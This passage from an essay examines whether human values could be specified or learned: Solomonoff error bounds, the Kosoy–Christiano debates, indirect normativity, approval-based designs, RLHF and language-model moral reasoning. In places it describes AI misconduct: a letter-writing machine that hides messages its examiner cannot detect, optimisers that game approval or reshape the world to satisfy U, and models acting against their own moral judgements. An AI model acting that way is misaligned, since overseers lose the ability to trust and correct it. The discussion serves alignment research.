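The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained linear probes, which multiply a model's internal activations by a list of weights, to predict the utility of each outcome. In the larger models, the probes were almost as accurate as the fitted table. If a probe could also rank outcomes unlike those used to train it, one list of weights would replace a table of any length. The list would still be a short description only relative to the model, because the probe relies on what the model has learned about kayaks, asteroids and elections. A model with 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 140 gigabytes.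 "Question this model and fit utilities to its answers" is a short extraction rule, but like the genome, the model gives only a very loose upper limit on the length of the resulting utility function.

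## Whether a short definition would make value learning feasible

Suppose Kosoy is right that a few pages of mathematics can define what it means for an agent to have a given utility function. A machine that used the definition to learn what people want would still need enough data about them and would have to compute, or at least approximate, U. Its designers would need a way to check the answer and would have to decide how much error they could tolerate.

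### How quickly a short process becomes predictable

A theorem by Solomonoff gives the most encouraging answer about data. Suppose a computable process μ produces a series of bits, such as a 1 for every morning on which the café's customer takes coffee and a 0 for every other morning. Before each bit, a predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior gives a probability that the next bit will be 1. As Hutter, in *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction*, recounts, the errors in these probabilities satisfy

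Σ over t of E[(M_t − μ_t)²] ≤ K(μ) · ln 2 / 2,

where M_t is the predictor's probability at step t and μ_t is the true one. The bound holds up to a constant that depends on the universal machine. For a process with a 1,000-bit description, the total is about 347, however long the series runs. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) gives a figure twice as large because it adds up the errors for both symbols, 0 and 1.

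The proof starts from the fact that μ is one of the hypotheses in the prior, so the predictor gives every possible record at least 2^(−K(μ)) times the probability that μ gives it. A code based on the predictor's probabilities is therefore at most about 1,000 bits longer than the best possible code, and every wrong probability contributes to that extra length. An error of 0.1 adds at least 0.029 bits on average, so the predictor can be wrong by that much at most about 34,700 times.

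A simpler argument works for processes that don't involve chance. If the predictor always guesses the bit with more of the prior's remaining weight behind it, each wrong guess eliminates at least half of that weight. The true program starts with a weight of 2^(−1000) and never loses any, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 errors. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* likewise puts the number of errors for such processes at about K(μ). When chance plays a part, some errors are unavoidable. If someone who knew μ would make a million errors, Solomonoff's predictor would make at most about 38,000 more, according to Hutter's results.

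The bound limits the number of errors but not when they occur. A process that changes its behaviour after a million steps takes only a few more bits to describe than one that never changes, and the predictor may assign high probability to the wrong outcome when the change comes. This matters a great deal for value learning because the important choices may be ones that nobody has faced before.

The bound also uses the description length of the whole process, which includes the person's beliefs, habits and surroundings as well as their goal. If a person's behaviour takes a billion bits to describe, the bound rises to 347 million even if the goal takes only 1,000 bits. A short extraction rule doesn't lower this figure, because the rule isn't part of what produces the data.

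### What prediction leaves open

A machine could predict the customer's choices perfectly without identifying what she wants. The three explanations of her choices, that she wants coffee, wants tea or follows a habit, give every record the same probability, so they define the same μ and the same bound. Solomonoff's predictor adds up the weights of all the programs that fit the record, without having to choose among them. To choose among the explanations, a machine needs a normative assumption, such as that people tend to succeed at their goals.

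*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly argues that machines can avoid fixing the target in advance by staying uncertain about it and learning it from behaviour, but that behaviour is still incomplete evidence of what people intend or value. The paper separates this difficulty from deciding what the target should be and from coping with a target that changes.

The bound becomes more useful if the data are judgements instead of choices. If people rate outcomes by some computable process, the predictor will learn to predict how they would rate an outcome, including any errors they regularly make.

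### What bounded substitutes give up

*The New AI* notes that Solomonoff's approach is uncomputable, so programs can only approximate it. Rules like Kosoy's, which weight each candidate for U by 2^(−K(U)), have the same problem.

One substitute is to consider fewer hypotheses. *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* proves error bounds for any chosen class of hypotheses, and notes that choosing the class well reduces the computation needed. With a million equally weighted hypotheses, the total expected squared error for a series of bits is at most half the natural logarithm of a million, or about 7. That is far better than 347, but it requires the true process to be among the million, and nobody has a list of a million models of human behaviour that is sure to include the right one.

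Kosoy proposed a bounded version of Solomonoff induction that covers processes a program can simulate efficiently. It would miss a person whose behaviour has a short description but takes too long to simulate.

### When U is known but too costly to use

A complete description of U may not be enough either. *Machines learning values* (Petersen, 2020) gives the example of a seating plan for a wedding. The hosts score how well each pair of guests would get on, and want the highest total score for pairs who share a table. For 100 guests, the 4,950 scores would take about 15,000 bits at three bits each. But there are about 6 × 10⁸⁵ ways to seat the guests at ten tables of ten, and in general even a supercomputer cannot find the best one in a reasonable time.

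The hosts can at least calculate the score of any plan they are shown. Kosoy and Christiano argued about utility functions for which even this is too hard. Kosoy raised the problem first, objecting to Christiano's proposal that U should be whatever a person would conclude after reflecting for a very long time. The program that simulates this reflection might be short enough to write down but need far too much computation to run. She thought a machine could reason about such a function without running it only if the function had structure the machine could exploit.

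She hoped that "generatable" functions would have enough structure. A function f is generatable if an efficient program can produce random pairs of a question x and an answer y such that the average answer to x is f(x). Such a program can exist even when nobody can calculate f(x) for a given x, as in public-key encryption. Anyone can pick a sentence, encrypt it with the public key, and record both the sentence and the encrypted text. Repeating this produces as many worked examples as a learner could want, but someone who has only an encrypted text can't feasibly decrypt it.

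A machine needs worked examples to learn by imitation, so Kosoy regarded generatable functions as roughly those that a machine can learn from labelled data. She planned to train a machine to infer utility functions by showing it many artificial agents with known goals, and then to apply the trained machine to people.

Christiano objected that a program can predict U as well as any efficient program can and still be inaccurate. To train a machine to act well, somebody has to score the actions it proposes, and worked examples don't provide those scores.

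Christiano's example is a machine that writes letters for a person who would be very unhappy if they contained hidden messages. An examiner can easily produce labelled examples by hiding messages in some letters and not in others. But the examiner can't tell whether a letter written by the machine contains a message, because a well-hidden message looks like random variation in the text. A machine that always hides messages therefore gets a high score when it should get a low one. Christiano admitted that the example was not ideal, since hiding a message is harder than writing an innocent letter. He preferred an example about whether a piece of work is original, although the gap in difficulty is smaller there.

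Kosoy conceded the objection and strengthened her condition to require an efficient program that produces a question x, waits for the machine's answer y, and then estimates U(x, y). The encryption example meets this condition if the machine's task is to recover the sentence, because the examiner chose the sentence and can mark any answer. The hidden-message example doesn't meet it, because the examiner didn't help write the letter.

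She thought her own training method would qualify. The examiner draws a utility function V at random, builds an artificial agent that pursues V, and shows the machine a record of the agent's actions. When the machine proposes an action, the examiner scores it by V. The examiner knows V from the start, so the score is available as long as V meets the condition.

Christiano doubted that human values meet this condition, because people care about things they can't detect, as the hidden message example shows. Kosoy's working hypothesis was that considering agents with arbitrary utility functions makes no sense, and that the allowed functions might all belong to her class. If she is wrong about people, a short extraction rule could return their utility function correctly and still leave the machine unable to score its next action.

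They also disagreed about whether a machine needs to score its actions. Christiano observed that people can pursue goals they can't evaluate. Someone could try to bring about whatever a long process of reflection would recommend, and in the meantime stay alive, gather resources and keep options open. He thought this would be good enough. Kosoy replied that people are good at only a few goals of this kind. In mathematics, for example, intuition about which statements are true comes from experience with proofs, so she expected it to be reliable only for statements with short proofs or refutations.

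### Training on simulated people

Kosoy's method needs artificial agents that resemble people, and Christiano doubted that anyone could build them in time. He argued that the agents and their worlds would have to be as sophisticated as people in the real world to be good practice for the real task. But a simulation of something even vaguely human would itself be a powerful AI system, so developers would have powerful AI, and need a solution, before they had the simulations. Language models that write convincingly like people fit this prediction, since they are among the powerful systems that developers now have to align.

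Kosoy thought the simulations could be much cruder, because they would need to be only as detailed as the machine's own model of people, and no machine models every neuron. Christiano replied that the machine must be unable to tell the simulated people from real ones, which is a much higher standard. For example, a machine may know that people can solve sudoku puzzles without being able to solve them itself. But it can easily check a finished grid, so it would detect that the simulated people never finish one.

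Kosoy answered that the simulator could give the simulated person the solution. The simulator fills in a grid, deletes most of the numbers to make the puzzle, and shows the simulated person the original. Christiano objected that some problems don't allow this. It may be possible to satisfy every condition in a long, randomly generated list of logical conditions, but finding out how can be extremely hard. Lists built around a known solution look different from truly random ones.

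Kosoy pointed out that some random lists have no solution, so a failure to solve one proves little. Christiano suggested using 1,000 lists, each with a two-thirds chance of having a solution, and asking for solutions to at least half. On average, 667 of the lists would have solutions, and at least 500 almost certainly would. Kosoy accepted that there might be abilities no efficient program can fake, but she doubted that a machine could learn to model people who had them. She thought that if it could, whatever made that possible might also let it infer their values. The exchange ended without agreement on this point.

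### Testing a rule that makes no predictions

Taylor objected that a wrong extraction rule in Kosoy's plan never produces a failed prediction. In response, Kosoy proposed testing the extracted function on simple scenarios with the help of a mathematical oracle, and also relying on principled reasons for trusting it.

She conceded that a function could easily pass such tests by handling simple cases properly, yet be satisfied by something horrible in complicated ones. She also considered defining manipulation formally, so that the oracle could answer questions about the function without manipulating the people who asked, but she had only rudimentary ideas about how to do this.

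We would have to rely mostly on the principled reasons, because testing can easily miss rare errors. Suppose the function ranks one scenario in 10,000 badly wrong. A hundred tests on scenarios chosen at random would miss the error 99% of the time, but if the bad scenario has the highest score, a powerful optimiser will look for it. Petersen notes that designers would normally fix a faulty recipe for values by trial and error, but with a superintelligent machine they would probably have no chance to correct the first error.

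### How much error is tolerable

Kosoy asks only for an approximation good enough to lead to an excellent future. Whether that is feasible depends on how fragile value is and on what people ask the machine to do. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith argues that it is a mistake to aim for AI systems whose values people would be happy to see optimised without limit. He sets out other goals, such as avoiding a takeover that flagrantly violates human interests. A rough model of values might be accurate enough if the machine has limited power and people can correct it.

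Even Yudkowsky has set a standard far below a complete theory of human values. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Matthew Barnett, 2023) quotes him as writing that he would settle for a powerful machine that does not kill everyone, and that current methods are not on course to provide even that. But he and his colleague Nate Soares doubt that partly human values would be enough. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that flourishing people are not the most efficient solution to most problems, so a superintelligence will produce them only if it cares about exactly that.

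A machine can also account for its uncertainty about U. Petersen describes a design by Bostrom, adapted from Dewey's, in which the machine acts on the average of many utility functions, weighted by how likely each one is to be right. Taylor suggested a more cautious approach that can lead to different choices. The machine keeps a class of priors and models of human error and guarantees at least some utility under all of them.

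| Plan | Utility if U₁ is right (60% likely) | Utility if U₂ is right (40% likely) | Weighted average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Moderate | 6 | 5 | 5.6 | 5 |

The bold plan does better on average, but the moderate one has a better worst case. Taylor's method seems safer when a mistake could be catastrophic, though neither method protects against the right function being missing from the list. Bostrom's design is also, in his words, "wildly computationally intractable". A machine that revises its estimate of U as the world changes may have an incentive to change the world so that U looks easy to satisfy. Kosoy's Physicalist Superimitation is meant to avoid this by using only the user's past.

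### Reflection and approval

People who doubt that anyone will find a short extraction rule have looked for approaches that don't need one. Bostrom uses the term "indirect normativity" for proposals that specify a process for working out what is valuable instead of the values themselves. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) claims to give the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, though he says he doesn't consider it an adequate solution. The goal refers to a simulated person in a virtual environment who thinks for a very long time and then writes down a utility function.

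The idea starts from the complexity thesis. In Arbital's *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano says his preferences probably have a utility function, but it is unlikely to have a simple specification, and he wouldn't know the specification anyway.

Describing the person who reflects is a large part of the difficulty. Kosoy noted that somebody would have to write the description by hand, which would take a great deal of neuroscience, or let the machine infer it from observations, which might allow a misleading simulation to fool the machine. Christiano later gave two reasons for changing the definition: a machine might not be able to reason about such a long computation, and the simulated people would live so differently from real ones that they might reach bad conclusions.

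His revised version refers to people who live in the real world under the protection of their AI. Each generation says what it wants its own future to look like, and may delegate the question to later generations. The machine has to predict only the kinds of things that any system able to gain power would need to predict. Wei Dai objected that the machine might predict some of these people badly, because they would live in futures it considers very unlikely. Christiano also noted that people who have become wiser might realise that something in their past went wrong but keep quiet about it, because correcting the mistake would mean they never existed.

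In Christiano's approval-based proposal, the machine takes whichever available action a person would rate highest, so it doesn't need utilities for whole worlds. To control the heating, it would predict how the householder would rate switching it on at five o'clock, and the householder would take the bills and the chance of frozen pipes into account. The designers don't have to decide what kind of object a utility function is.

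Kosoy objected that approval matters less than consequences. A paperclip maximiser is bad because it kills everyone, no matter who approved of it. She feared that a machine optimising for approval would find plans that merely look wonderful, or ideas that spread because they are persuasive. Christiano answered that people approve of plans largely because they like the consequences. His answer assumes they can see the consequences, which they can't in the hidden-message case. Christiano thought approval-based designs still needed a way to oversee a machine that knows things the overseer doesn't, and said he would feel very good about them if somebody found one.

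### Learning from human ratings

Developers already train language models on human judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), this method and its main alternatives assume that a reward or utility function represents human preferences well. In this method, the function is the second model, a neural network with a very long description, and it scores answers rather than complete histories of the world.

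| Route | What designers have to supply | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction rule | A definition of agents and their goals | Rankings of simple scenarios |
| Long reflection | A description of a person and a setting for reflection | Short stretches of reflection |
| Approval of actions | A person to ask and a way of asking | Predicted approval against real approval |
| Ratings | Raters, instructions and examples | Predicted ratings against new ratings |

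The last two routes get feedback because they predict something people actually do. Like any method that learns from ratings, they also learn the raters' mistakes. Cross and colleagues describe such feedback as a partial encoding of human values.

Ratings also don't specify what the raters are supposed to measure. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a Google paper from August 2026, reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that most don't define values and use preferences as a stand-in. It also reports that researchers are replacing human annotators with synthetic data and language models that act as judges. When they do, the test in the last row of the table no longer compares the model with people.

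*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to any fixed formal statement of values, whether a reward function, a list of principles or a utility function. It argues that values are plural, so no consistent formal object can capture them completely, and that any encoding will eventually fit new situations badly. The paper mainly objects to specifications that resist revision. On that reading, the objection applies fully to a machine that computes U once and then defends it, but much less to one that treats U as something it is still learning about.

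### Whether language models have solved the specification problem

Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had made the problem of specifying human values look much easier. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI had often cited the complexity of value as a reason to expect this problem to be hard. GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as reliably as an average person, and it gave its answers openly, in words. Barnett predicted that programmers could soon use such a model as an adequate "human value function". He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

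Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of value makes it hard to get human values into a machine's preferences. Designers might get a goal right by luck if it took one bit to specify, but there are far more ways to get it wrong if it takes a great many bits.

A participant in the discussion restated the dispute in terms of program length. Once the language model exists, "call GPT and ask it what's good" is a very short instruction. In the language of algorithmic information theory, if W is the language model, then

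K(U) ≤ K(W) + K(U | W) + c,

where K(U | W) is the length of the shortest program that computes U with W available for free. K(U) can be enormous while K(U | W) is tiny. Another participant answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is also very short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Defenders of Barnett's view replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the machine and read its reasoning directly.

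The defenders seem right that this is a real difference from the phone call. But a short pointer to the right goal is useful only if training selects it over other short pointers. "What the raters will approve of" and "what would be good for the raters" may be almost equally short once W is available, and they differ whenever the raters are wrong. One commenter suggested that, among goals that do equally well in training, what matters is how simple each one is relative to the machine's model of the world.

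Part of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. If it means what people say when asked, GPT-4 could already state human values in 2023. If it means what people would want after long reflection, a model trained on what people write has no direct evidence of them. GPT-4's success also doesn't show that human values have a short description. A commenter estimated that the model was about a thousand times as large as the human genome, so it had ample room for very complex values. Success by a model much smaller than the genome would be more surprising.

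Newer models have a better grasp of moral considerations. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) asked leading models to write marking schemes for analyses of moral cases and compared them with schemes written by people. The models' schemes captured 83–89% of the considerations in the human ones and contained more than twice as many distinct relevant considerations. The paper concludes that models can identify morally relevant facts and turn them into considerations, but it treats weighing those considerations as a further ability, which this comparison doesn't test. A utility function depends as much on the weights as on the considerations, as shown by the example of the restaurant agent that served countless meals to customers who hated them.

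*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) draws on a distinction by Haas and colleagues between giving acceptable answers and giving them for the right reasons. A model could imitate moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it, and a test of its answers alone would not reveal this. Behavioural evidence supports this worry. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) asks a model to judge an action as an observer, then puts it in the same situation as the agent and records what it does. Models sometimes take actions they have just judged wrong. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that this gap between judgement and action widens sharply when models act autonomously. Models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when their goals conflict or they come under social pressure.

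These results count against *The dissolution of AI safety*, an essay that denies any gap between a language model's understanding of ethics and its caring about ethics. It argues that a model has no lasting hidden state in which to keep a different opinion, so there is nothing beyond the text it produces, which consistently reflects human judgements. But a model without memory can still respond differently to different situations, and the experiments show that it does. Yudkowsky and Soares think even consistent helpfulness would prove little. Asked on the podcast Clearer Thinking in 2025 why helpful chatbots should not give people hope, Soares drew an analogy to human evolution, in which people have learned what natural selection favours but still use contraception.

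Researchers who build these systems are more optimistic about current models than about future ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic described most current language models as "pretty well aligned". In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), Jan Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet. Hubinger agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. An overseer of such systems would be like the examiner with the letters, who can recognise only the messages he hid himself.
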